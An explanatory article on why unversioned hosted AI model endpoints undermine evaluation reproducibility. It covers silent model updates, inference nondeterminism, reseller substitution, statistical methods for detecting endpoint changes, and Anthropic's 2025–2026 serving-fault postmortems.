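# Unversioned AI model endpoints and the reproducibility of evaluations

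## What can change behind a model's name?

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. Researchers give the model a set of tasks, score its outputs and publish the result, which others compare with later results or try to check. Many of these models run only on the computers of the companies that sell access to them. La Malfa, Petrov and colleagues pointed out in *Language-Models-as-a-Service* (2023) that these companies update their models continuously and often replace old ones, sometimes with little notice. Users reach such a model through an endpoint, which is the address and model name their programs send requests to. The company can change the model without changing its name, so two scores published under one name may describe two different systems.

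In September 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek almost changed the model behind one of its model names. When it released a new model, V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek (2026) announced that from 04:00 UTC on 14 September it would send all requests for its older V4 Pro model to V4.1-Flash until V4.1-Pro was ready. Programs that requested `deepseek-v4-pro` would have kept working, but a different model would have written the answers. According to IT之家's *DeepSeek将继续提供V4 Pro API调用服务* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company announced the plan on 9 September, postponed it on the 10th and dropped it on the 11th. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) gives user demand as the reason. The original announcement still shows the abandoned plan, so anyone who relied on that page alone would record a change that never happened.

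The smaller model in the same family did change in this way. Under the name `deepseek-v4-flash`, DeepSeek served a preview version from 24 April 2026, a version with further training from 31 July, and V4.1-Flash, which has a new architecture, from 10 September. The company's older name `deepseek-chat` referred to at least ten models between May 2024 and April 2026. One replacement, in March 2025, raised the score on the AIME mathematics test from 39.6 to 59.4. DeepSeek announced all of these changes, unlike silent changes, which a provider does not tell its users about.

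Names like `deepseek-chat` are aliases, which the provider can point at a different model over time. A snapshot is a dated version that the provider says it will not alter. Pinning means requesting a snapshot by name instead of using the alias. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) count three dated versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, from May, August and November 2024, and note that the default may move with each release. A researcher who requests plain GPT-4o gets whichever version is the default that day, while one who pins the August version should keep getting it until its retirement, when the provider stops serving it.

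Documentation can also link an alias to a version. TechNode reported that DeepSeek listed the current version of `deepseek-v4-pro` as DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813. This helps a researcher who records the version label on the day of the test, but the request itself still contains only the alias.

### From the request to the answer

Suppose an evaluator's program sends a mathematics question from a benchmark to a hosted model. The request contains the model name, the question and perhaps a few settings. It then typically passes through several layers that the provider controls, though the steps vary between providers and may come in a different order.

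The provider's software first looks up which model the name currently stands for, then routes the request to a group of machines that runs it. The model can differ from one request to the next. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists some of a provider's options, including switching to a lighter model at busy times and serving different variants depending on the query's characteristics. The paper presents these as possibilities and does not accuse any particular company.

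The provider may then add a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's words and that chat products usually hide. Language models react strongly to small differences in wording, so an edit to the system prompt can shift behaviour without any change to the model itself. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt shaped the answers given to users of Grok, the model built into the social platform X. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

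A provider can also change the weights, the billions of numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it responds to text. It can train them further, as DeepSeek did with V4 Flash in July 2026, when it kept the architecture and size and redid only the last stage of training. Or it can quantize them, which means storing each number with fewer digits so that the model takes less memory and costs less to run. Both changes can alter the answers, although users would probably call only the retrained version a new model.

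Inference software uses the weights to carry out the model's arithmetic, usually on graphics processors (GPUs). Providers replace both the software and the hardware to improve speed and reduce cost. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) cites a comparison in which switching only the inference software moved benchmark scores by as much as 16.6 points. An evaluator who saw a drop that large would naturally suspect that the weights had changed.

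The model outputs a list of probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word), and decoding settings determine how the software picks a token from that list. Users can often choose some of these settings, but Michaelov and colleagues observe that providers of closed models generally do not state the full decoding method.

A safety filter may check the question, the answer or both before the user sees the answer, and may replace the answer with a refusal. Some filters are visible and optional, such as the setting DeepSeek added in November 2026, which reviews input and output and returns a refusal marker when it finds a risk. Others are undocumented and run on every request. Some products also let the model search the web or use a calculator, and the answer then depends on those tools too.

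The evaluator sees only the final answer. With a closed system, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the behaviour comes from the language model and how much from the rest of the system, which Michaelov and colleagues call the credit assignment problem. Pinning does not fully solve this problem, because a promise to keep a snapshot unaltered may cover the weights but not the filter or the inference software. Chauvin and colleagues add that users have no practical way to verify the promise.

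### Why identical requests get different answers

Answers also vary when the provider has changed nothing. Part of this variation is deliberate. For each possible next token $i$ the model computes a score $z_i$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with a setting called the temperature, $T$:

$$P(i,T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

It then draws a token at random according to those probabilities. If there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance of being drawn at a temperature of 1 and an 88% chance at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, that chance approaches 100%, and in practice the software takes the highest-scoring token every time when the temperature is set to zero.

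Many evaluators set the temperature to zero for this reason, expecting one fixed answer per question, but the answers can still vary. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists benchmark runs and automated scoring among the practices that rely on this expectation. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab asked an openly available model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

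The cause is that computers keep a limited number of digits when they add, so the order of the additions affects the result. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests in a batch, and the batch's size affects the order in which the chips add up each customer's numbers. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digit can determine which one is chosen, and every later token builds on that choice. The server would produce the same output again given the same batch, but users can't control how many other people are sending requests. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant routines so that batch size no longer mattered, and all 1,000 answers then came out identical. In a separate speed test, the faster of its two deterministic versions took 42 seconds to do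 a job that took the standard software 26, which may explain why a provider would hesitate to adopt it.

Hardware has a similar effect. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the number and type of GPUs altered a model's output at temperature zero, and a large provider may send successive requests to different machines. Caching can also change the output. When a request begins with text the server has recently processed, it can reuse the stored results, and the arithmetic then runs in a slightly different order.

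*Same Request, Different Answer* isolated this effect by sending requests one at a time, so that batching could not affect the results. With cache reuse off, repeated runs produced identical tokens in all ten configurations. With it on, one small model's answers differed from those computed without reuse in 37.4% of multi-step tasks, and in 82.5% once the weights were quantized to four bits. These rates come from software that people run on their own machines and may not carry over to a company's endpoint, though companies also use caching, as DeepSeek has since August 2024.

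It is less clear whether such variation matters for a published score. In the caching experiment's test on school mathematics, some answers flipped from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable net change in accuracy. However, *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy moved by double-digit percentages between repeated runs of the same test at temperature zero. The size of the effect evidently depends on the model and the task, so an evaluator has to repeat the run to measure it.

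Chauvin and colleagues separate this variation from a real change by treating each response as a draw from a probability distribution. They count two endpoints, or one endpoint at two dates, as equivalent only if that distribution is the same for every prompt. When they sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks in August 2025, the probabilities it returned fluctuated around a stable average, which is ordinary variation. A lasting shift in that average would be a change in the endpoint, whichever layer caused it. By this definition, the inference software can contribute to both, since it makes answers vary even when it is unchanged and can shift the whole distribution when the provider replaces it.

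### The model as subject and as instrument

A hosted model can be either the tested model or a judge model in an evaluation. The tested model is the one whose abilities or behaviour the evaluation is meant to measure. A judge model scores or labels the outputs of others, for instance by grading essays or deciding which of two replies is more helpful. It is part of the measuring instrument, along with the questions and the scoring code. After an endpoint is updated, a higher score may reflect a real improvement if the endpoint serves the tested model, but if it serves the judge, the same essays may receive different grades. The second case is instrument drift, a change over time in the scores an instrument gives to things that have not changed.

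Both possibilities fit into one sum:

observed change = change in the thing measured + change in the instrument + noise

Noise here means the ordinary variation between identical requests, together with the luck of which questions are in the test. Repeating the runs and adding questions reduce it, but they don't separate a change in the tested endpoint from a change in the instrument, because any split between the two could explain the difference in scores. The evaluator has to keep one of them fixed. If a judge scores the same stored essays in March and again in September, any difference beyond noise is drift in the judge. If the questions are fixed and the scoring program runs on the evaluator's own computer, a lasting difference comes from the tested endpoint. An evaluation that uses hosted models as both the tested model and the judge has neither safeguard. The sum also assumes that the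 instrument shifts by the same amount for everything it scores. A new judge that is harsher only on long answers breaks that assumption, and with it what psychometricians call measurement invariance.

A report from November 2026 shows how hard it can be to separate the terms. 快科技's *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026) described a developer's private test of 50 tasks, on which the August version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro had passed 24 and the model then answering under the V4 Pro name passed 32. The outlet concluded that DeepSeek had quietly updated the model, but DeepSeek's log has no entry for such an update. If the two runs were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 10 percentage points, so a gain of 16 points would be only suggestive. The evidence is somewhat stronger than this calculation implies, because both runs apparently used the same tasks and the gap appeared mainly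 in tasks that the model could complete three times in a row. But the article does not establish that the developer's test software had stayed the same since August, so a change in that software remains a possible explanation.

Research on language testing has met the same problem with the models that now grade second-language learners' work. *Conditional validity in LLM-mediated L2 assessment*, a systematic review, found five studies that had submitted identical work to the same model more than once. The differences between repeat scores ranged from negligible to two or more points on the grading scale. The review treats stability across repeated runs and stability across model versions as separate questions, which correspond to the noise and instrument terms above. Fourteen of the studies it covered (27%) did not report the model version at all, so their readers cannot tell which instrument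 produced the grades.

### Values, findings and conclusions

Whether a change behind the name undermines a published result depends on what the authors claimed. *Three Dimensions of Reproducibility in Natural Language Processing* (Cohen, Xia and colleagues, 2018) reserves "replicability" for the ability to repeat an experiment and "reproducibility" for whether its outcomes are the same. It divides outcomes into three levels. A value is a number, such as an accuracy of 71%. A finding is a relationship between values, such as one system scoring higher than another. A conclusion is a broader statement drawn from the findings.

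A result can be reproduced at one level and not at another, even without a hosted model. Cohen and colleagues twice measured how often negation occurs in the same collection of texts, and their two published averages differed by roughly a factor of two. It is also not always obvious when a value counts as reproduced. They cite a 1978 estimate of the information content of written English, 1.3 bits, which was described as agreeing well with Claude Shannon's earlier estimate, although Shannon had given a range. For a hosted model, the tolerance must be at least as large as the noise between repeated runs, and an evaluator who ran the test once does not know how large that noise is.

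Updates can change the ranking of models as well as their scores, because providers update their models one at a time. In its log entry of 31 July 2026, DeepSeek put the retrained V4 Flash far ahead of the V4 Pro preview. Two weeks later the company updated V4 Pro, which scored 87.9 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, against 82.7 for V4 Flash. On 10 September it pointed `deepseek-v4-flash` at V4.1-Flash, which scored 90.6. By DeepSeek's own figures, the order had reversed twice in four weeks. A paper from late August reporting that `deepseek-v4-pro` beats `deepseek-v4-flash` would have failed a check in mid-September. If the paper had specified the 13 August version of Pro and the 31 July version of Flash, its finding would still stand for those two models, but nobody could have repeated the Flash half of the experiment through DeepSeek's endpoint.

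## Can an outsider tell that an endpoint has changed, and how often does it happen?

Outsiders can easily date DeepSeek's changes from its published log. When a provider publishes no such log, an outsider can often detect a change by sending the endpoint the same requests at intervals and comparing the answers. Most of the field evidence concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies host. In the largest study, endpoints serving these models shifted noticeably about once a year on average. Researchers know much less about proprietary models, which only the developer and its partners serve.

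The simplest check would be a label supplied by the provider. OpenAI's older API returns a `system_fingerprint` with each answer, which the documentation says identifies the configuration that handled the request. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these labels from six OpenAI model names between March and May 2026, using the same prompt and settings throughout. The number of different labels ranged from 37 for one dated snapshot of GPT-4o to 223 for plain `gpt-4.1`, and no label accounted for more than 19% of a name's answers. A label that varies this much is of little use to an evaluator. The variation is also weak evidence that the models' behaviour changed, because the study did not compare answers with different labels. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated.

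### Comparing two samples of answers

Without a usable label, the evaluator has to work from the answers. Because these vary even when the model hasn't changed, a single different answer proves little. Statisticians treat this as a two-sample problem, asking whether a set of answers from March and a set from September could have come from the same probability distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) frame language model auditing this way in *Model Equality Testing*.

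The test assumes that the two distributions are identical and computes a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one under that assumption. The evaluator raises an alarm when the p-value falls below a chosen threshold, often 5%. That threshold is also the rate of false alarms when nothing has changed. The test's power is the share of real changes it catches at that threshold.

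An evaluator can compare an endpoint's answers with answers from another source. For an open-weight model, the evaluator can run the published weights on a private machine and check whether the hosted copy matches. For a reseller's endpoint, the evaluator can use the official endpoint as the reference. Only a comparison with the endpoint's own earlier answers shows change over time.

### Log-probability tracking

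An answer shows which token the software picked, but not how likely the other candidates were. Some endpoints also return log probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens. Chauvin and colleagues built a cheap monitor that uses these values. It sends the single letter "x", requests one token in reply and records the log probabilities of the top 5 to 20 candidates, depending on the provider. It repeats the request several times on each date. If a token is missing from one response but appears in others, the program assigns it the lowest log probability in the response that lacks it, since the true value cannot be higher.

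The program then averages each token's log probability at each date. With $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ as the two averages for token $i$, and $n$ tokens in all, the test statistic is

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Suppose three tokens average −0.5, −1.5 and −3.0 in March, and −0.6, −1.4 and −3.4 in September. The absolute differences are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, so $S$ is 0.6 divided by 3, or 0.2.

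Whether 0.2 is large depends on how much the results vary by chance, which a permutation test estimates from the same data. The test pools the responses from both dates, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of the original size and recomputes $S$. If the date makes no difference, the real split should give a value of $S$ typical of the random splits. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an $S$ at least as large as the real one. Very small samples cannot produce a convincing result. Three responses from each date allow only 20 splits, and the real split and its mirror image always give the same $S$, so the p-value cannot fall below 10%. Ten responses from each date allow 184,756 splits, so the p-value can fall much lower.

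The team built a benchmark called TinyChange to measure how small a change log-probability tracking could detect. They took five open-weight models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights and made 58 altered versions of each by training it on up to 512 more examples, deleting some weights or adding random noise. They compared the method with two others. One was model equality testing, which needs only text. The other was repeatedly asking the model 100 algebra questions from MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice test, and looking for changes in accuracy.

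Each method's score was its AUC, the probability that it gives a changed model a higher statistic than an unchanged one. Guessing would score 0.5. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, the algebra questions 0.878 and model equality testing 0.670. The confidence intervals of the top two overlap widely, so log-probability tracking's lead over the algebra questions is uncertain. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly sampling would cost \$0.14 with log probabilities, \$332 with the algebra questions and \$146 with model equality testing.

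The new method also caught smaller changes. It reliably detected the deletion of one weight in 1,024, while the algebra questions worked only when one in 16 was deleted, and model equality testing only when half were. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less than ordinary training.

### How often hosted models changed

The same team monitored 189 live endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and collected over 1.7 million responses. They had no list of true changes to check against, so they set a strict threshold. Their program compared each run of 24 responses with the next 24 and reported a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An $S$ of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities moved by a factor of roughly 2.7, which on the log scale is five times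 the shift in the example above. The count therefore leaves out many of the small changes that the method could detect in the laboratory.

The alarm went off 37 times, on 29 endpoints, and 34 of the 37 suspected changes affected open-weight models. It would be easy to conclude from this that proprietary models hardly ever change, but the study also spent most of its time watching open-weight ones. The provider totals allow a fairer comparison:

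| Provider | Endpoints | Endpoint-years watched | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Seven hosts of open-weight models | 152 | 31.5 | 34 | 1.1 |

Azure is Microsoft's cloud service, which sells access to OpenAI's models among others. If all four of its endpoints served proprietary models, the study covered 37 proprietary endpoints for a total of 11.3 endpoint-years and found three changes, or 0.27 per endpoint per year. The rate for open-weight models was about four times as high. This is some evidence that proprietary endpoints change less often, but an estimate based on three events is very imprecise. The study found no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years at OpenAI, but this doesn't rule out occasional changes. If each endpoint changed at random once every 2.3 years on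 average, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in that time. The ten providers did not include Anthropic or Google, so the study gives no rate for Claude or Gemini.

The August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o was one of the OpenAI endpoints that triggered no alarm between June and December 2025. In the spring of 2026, it returned 129 different `system_fingerprint` labels. The two periods do not overlap, but the contrast suggests that most label changes have little effect on the answers.

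The 37 changes are still only suspected. When the team asked four providers about earlier alarms, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. At least one alarm was probably trivial, because on an endpoint hosted by Chutes the probabilities stayed the same and only the text attached to the tokens changed.

### Methods that need only the text

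Log-probability tracking works on a minority of endpoints. The team sent requests to every endpoint listed on OpenRouter, a gateway to several hundred models, and 164 of the 710 that responded (23%) returned log probabilities. For the others, an evaluator has to detect changes from the output text alone.

Model equality testing checks whether an endpoint has changed by counting the positions at which two answers to the same prompt agree. If the endpoint has not changed, a March answer should agree with a September answer about as often as with another March answer. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, adds the average agreement within each month's answers and subtracts twice the average agreement between the two months. If answers from the same month agree at 12 positions on average and answers from different months agree at 9, the result is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. An unchanged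 endpoint would give a result of about zero.

Gao and colleagues' test, using 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, detected models that were quantized or watermarked (altered so that their text carries a hidden statistical pattern) with a median power of 77.4%. In the summer of 2024 they applied it to 31 endpoints at nine companies, all serving versions of Meta's Llama, and found that 11 did not match the weights Meta had released, including every Perplexity endpoint. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Only two of the nine companies disclosed any optimization that would alter the answers. These results show how often hosted copies differed from the original at one time, not how often they changed.

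*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of paid requests to one per prompt. The evaluator sends each prompt to the hosted model once and has a trusted local copy of the model answer it 100 times. A program scores each answer by how far down the local model's list of likely tokens its tokens tend to fall, then finds the percentile of the hosted answer's score among the 100 local scores. If the two models are the same, the percentiles from many prompts should spread evenly between 0 and 1, so percentiles that bunch together indicate that the models differ.

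On live services, this test found a difference in at least 96% of repeated trials for Llama 3.2 3B as served by Nebius and Novita. For a Mistral model served by Hugging Face, the older test, model equality testing, found a difference in every trial, while the new test found one in 19%. The results differed because the service dropped the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position and threw off the older test's position-by-position comparison. After the team restored the space, the older test's rate fell to 21%.

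The rank-based test could barely detect 8-bit quantization in two of the three models tested. It also needs a local copy of the model, which rules out proprietary models.

A much cheaper text-only method uses prompts for which the model's most likely next tokens are almost exactly tied. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) call these border inputs in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. Suppose two tokens are tied, and a small update raises one token's score 0.1 above the other's. At a temperature of 1, that token's chance of being picked rises from 50% to 52.5%, and an evaluator would need thousands of answers to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, the same update raises its chance to 99.995%.

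Exact ties between tokens should be extremely rare, but rounding and noise in hosted models make them common enough to find by trial and error. The method, B3IT, sends short random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce different answers. It samples five of these prompts 50 times each as a reference, and later checks need only three answers per prompt. If the endpoint hasn't changed and two tokens are evenly tied, a prompt has a one in four chance of producing the same token all three times, so all five prompts would do this by chance in about one check in a thousand.

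On an extended version of TinyChange, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at \$2.20 for a year of hourly checks, while the best competing text-only method cost \$67 and reached 0.88. The team found border inputs on up to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In an earlier run, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year. That is nearly three times the overall rate in the log-probability study, but the observation period was short, the endpoints were mostly cheap ones, and the alarm rule was different. One of the eight changes matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which shows that on 29 January the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a newer one with 14 billion.

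Long-running monitors also produce false alarms. A test with a 5% threshold, run every hour on an endpoint that never changes, would raise about 438 a year. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, deal with this by accumulating evidence over successive checks and raising an alarm only when the total is strong enough. Each check sends 800 short requests drawn from a fixed set of prompts. Software converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measures how far these have moved from those in the first check. In trials on a model that the team hosted, the monitor detected a new model version, different inference software and 8-bit quantization at the next check. It needed 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

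In November 2025 the team monitored several companies that served the same open-weight model, Kimi K2. The endpoint run by its developer, Moonshot AI, showed no change, while nearly every new fingerprint of DeepInfra's endpoint set off an alarm. The DeepInfra result is hard to interpret, because an endpoint that spreads requests over machines with different setups could appear to change constantly even if nobody had updated it. A month later the monitor flagged Parasail, another host, and the company confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. In these monitoring studies, providers' own statements support only that alarm and the one matching Together AI's changelog.

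### Resellers

The risk of getting a different model is greater when a researcher buys access through an intermediary. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that resell proprietary models through undisclosed routes, often to people in countries where the official service is unavailable. It found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. It also tested 24 endpoints from three popular services against fingerprints of the official models. Eleven failed, and another three deviated substantially. On MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers.

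The failure rate applies only to those three services, which the team chose partly for their popularity. A fingerprint match to another model is strong evidence of substitution but not proof. A loss of more than 46 points is far larger than repeated runs or a missing space would normally cause. Anyone who used these endpoints to evaluate Gemini 2.5 Flash on medical questions would have published a score that was far too low, whichever model was answering.

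*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of ten commercial gateways that also found silent substitutions, along with lost conversation history and incorrect bills. The audit counts a change of `system_fingerprint` during a conversation as one of several signs that the gateway has switched models. That sign should be read with caution, because OpenAI's own endpoints return dozens of different fingerprints under a single model name.

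Comparing a reseller with its own past may not help much. *KBF* (2026), a paper on auditing resellers, excludes log-probability tracking, B3IT and behavioural fingerprints from its comparison because resellers change their suppliers and settings so often. It is more useful to compare the reseller with the official endpoint. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) do this with five simple prompts that have the model choose from a fixed set of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in which options they choose most often, so the pattern of choices helps to identify them.

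An audit takes 250 requests and cost between \$0.003 and \$0.048 for the four models the team priced. For those four, the test reached the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time, whether the endpoint served the claimed model or one of 15 substitutes. These were controlled trials, not a survey of real resellers. A changed system prompt or decoding setting could also trigger an alarm even when the endpoint served the claimed model. The test needs neither log probabilities nor a local copy of the model, so an evaluator could presumably also use it to compare a proprietary endpoint's current outputs with its earlier ones, although the paper does not try this.

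### Limits of outside monitoring

A statistically clear change in an endpoint may not affect the benchmark an evaluator cares about. Gao and colleagues found that their distance measure was only moderately related to differences in accuracy on HumanEval, a programming test ($R^2$ = 0.392). Some pairs of endpoints were far apart even though both scored below 10%, because they got the problems wrong in different ways. The sensible response to a detected change is to rerun the benchmark, and a cheap monitor is valuable mainly because it shows when that expense is worthwhile.

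The absence of an alarm is harder to interpret, because a monitor can miss some kinds of change. The paper that introduced log-probability tracking acknowledges that a monitor that reads one token after the letter "x" would miss a change that only shortens long answers. Such a monitor would probably also miss a new safety filter that acts only on dangerous requests. Faults that affect only some requests are also hard to detect. The B3IT paper cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A fault of that size moves an average over all requests by only 16% of its effect on the affected requests, which may not be enough to trigger a strict alarm.

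Providers can also hinder monitoring, deliberately or not. In September 2025 OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, which makes one-token monitoring there more expensive, though its own API still allowed shorter replies. An hourly request consisting of the letter "x" is easy to spot, and a dishonest provider could send it to the old model while everyone else got the new one. Chauvin and colleagues think this unlikely, because being caught would damage a company's reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

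The rank-based test is harder to evade because it can use ordinary questions from real conversations, but Zhu and colleagues have not tried it against a provider that knows how it works. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that simple fingerprinting cannot prove identity if the provider can identify the probes and adjust a new configuration to give the expected answers. Proving identity in that case would require the provider's cooperation.

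## Does a pinned version stay the same?

Pinning a snapshot may fix the model's weights, but the rest of the system can still change. Three episodes at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, show how such changes can affect a model's answers. These episodes are easy to study because Anthropic described them in some detail. They do not show that its endpoints are less stable than other providers'.

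### Three overlapping faults in 2025

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three separate faults in the systems that serve the models. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs) and sells access through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

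One fault, which began on 5 August, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming version able to read a million tokens at once. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% in the worst hour of 31 August (InfoQ, 2025), so the average for the month was far lower. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had reached the wrong server, follow-up messages would probably go there too. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message misrouted.

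From 25 August, a misconfiguration of the TPU servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. As a result, Thai or Chinese characters turned up in some English answers, and some code had syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The last fault affected the choice of the next token. To save time, the TPU software used an approximate method to find the most probable candidates. A bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made this method return completely wrong results, which could exclude the most probable token. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. In December 2024, Anthropic had written a workaround for a problem at temperature zero, and it happened to hide the bug. Engineers removed the workaround on 26 August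 because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Haiku 3.5 and thought it had probably affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

Anthropic blamed infrastructure for all three faults and said that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. If that is right, the weights never changed, and pinning a version of Sonnet 4 would have given no protection. Two researchers testing the same version on the same afternoon could have faced very different risks on different platforms. At most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock went to the wrong servers, compared with fewer than 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

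Anthropic's repair replaced the approximate method with an exact one. The company warned that this might slightly change results for users of top-p, a decoding setting that restricts the choice to the most probable tokens, and suggested that some of them might want to adjust the setting. So even a researcher who waited for the fix may not have been using exactly the same endpoint as in July.

### How a partial fault affects a score

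Suppose a model normally answers 80% of a benchmark's questions correctly, but only 60% when a request goes to the wrong server. The 20-point loss is an assumption, since the postmortem does not put a number on the damage. If 16% of requests go astray, the expected score falls by 0.16 × 20 = 3.2 points, to 76.8%. With 500 questions, the standard error of a score near 80% is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{500}}\approx 0.018$$

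or 1.8 points. An evaluator who somehow knew that the normal score was exactly 80% would still have less than an even chance of finding the drop statistically significant at the 5% level. For most of August, when about 0.8% of requests went astray, the expected loss would have been 0.16 points. The benchmark would need about 250,000 questions for a loss that small to equal two standard errors.

This calculation assumes that each question has an independent chance of reaching the wrong server, which isn't true under sticky routing. In the extreme case, the first request determines the route for the whole run, so 16% of evaluators would get about 60% and the rest about 80%. The average would still be 76.8%, but evaluators' scores would have a standard deviation of about 7.6 points, while each evaluator would report a standard error of only about 2. Two careful teams could publish results about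 20 points apart for the same pinned version.

Most evaluations would fall between these cases. Anthropic said the stickiness applied to follow-up messages, so a quiz that sends each question separately would probably be closer to the independent case. In a test of agents, each task may take dozens of successive requests, and a task that started on the wrong server would probably finish there. A run of 100 tasks with 50 requests each would then give about 100 independent chances of misrouting, not 5,000.

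Anthropic took weeks to diagnose the faults, even though it had access to the servers. Its evaluations did not detect the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. Anthropic has since said it will run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

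On 9 September, five weeks after the Sonnet 4 routing fault began, Anthropic published the fault's dates in *Model output quality* (2025), an incident report on its public status page. An evaluator who wanted to discard affected runs would have had to wait until then. The report listed Anthropic's own API among the affected services and gave 4 September as the end of the fault. According to the postmortem, Anthropic corrected the routing logic on 4 September but did not finish rolling out the fix until 18 September. A researcher who relied on the status page and repeated a test on 10 September might still have reached a server with the old routing.

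### Changes in the product around the model

In the spring of 2026 users complained again, this time mainly about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three changes, all of them in the software around the model:

| Change | In effect in 2026 | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
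| System prompt instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Claude Code sends the API a reasoning effort setting that controls how long the model thinks before it answers. Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic explained the change in a message in the product, and most users kept the new default.

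The bug came from an attempt to save computation. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once. Instead, it kept deleting old reasoning on every later turn, so the model gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, became forgetful and repeated itself. Two unrelated experiments inside Anthropic made the problem hard to reproduce, and staff needed more than a week to find the cause.

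The new instruction limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, unless the task required more detail, 100 words in its final answer. Anthropic had tested the instruction internally for weeks and found no loss of quality. After the complaints, it ran a broader set of evaluations while removing individual lines of the prompt, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

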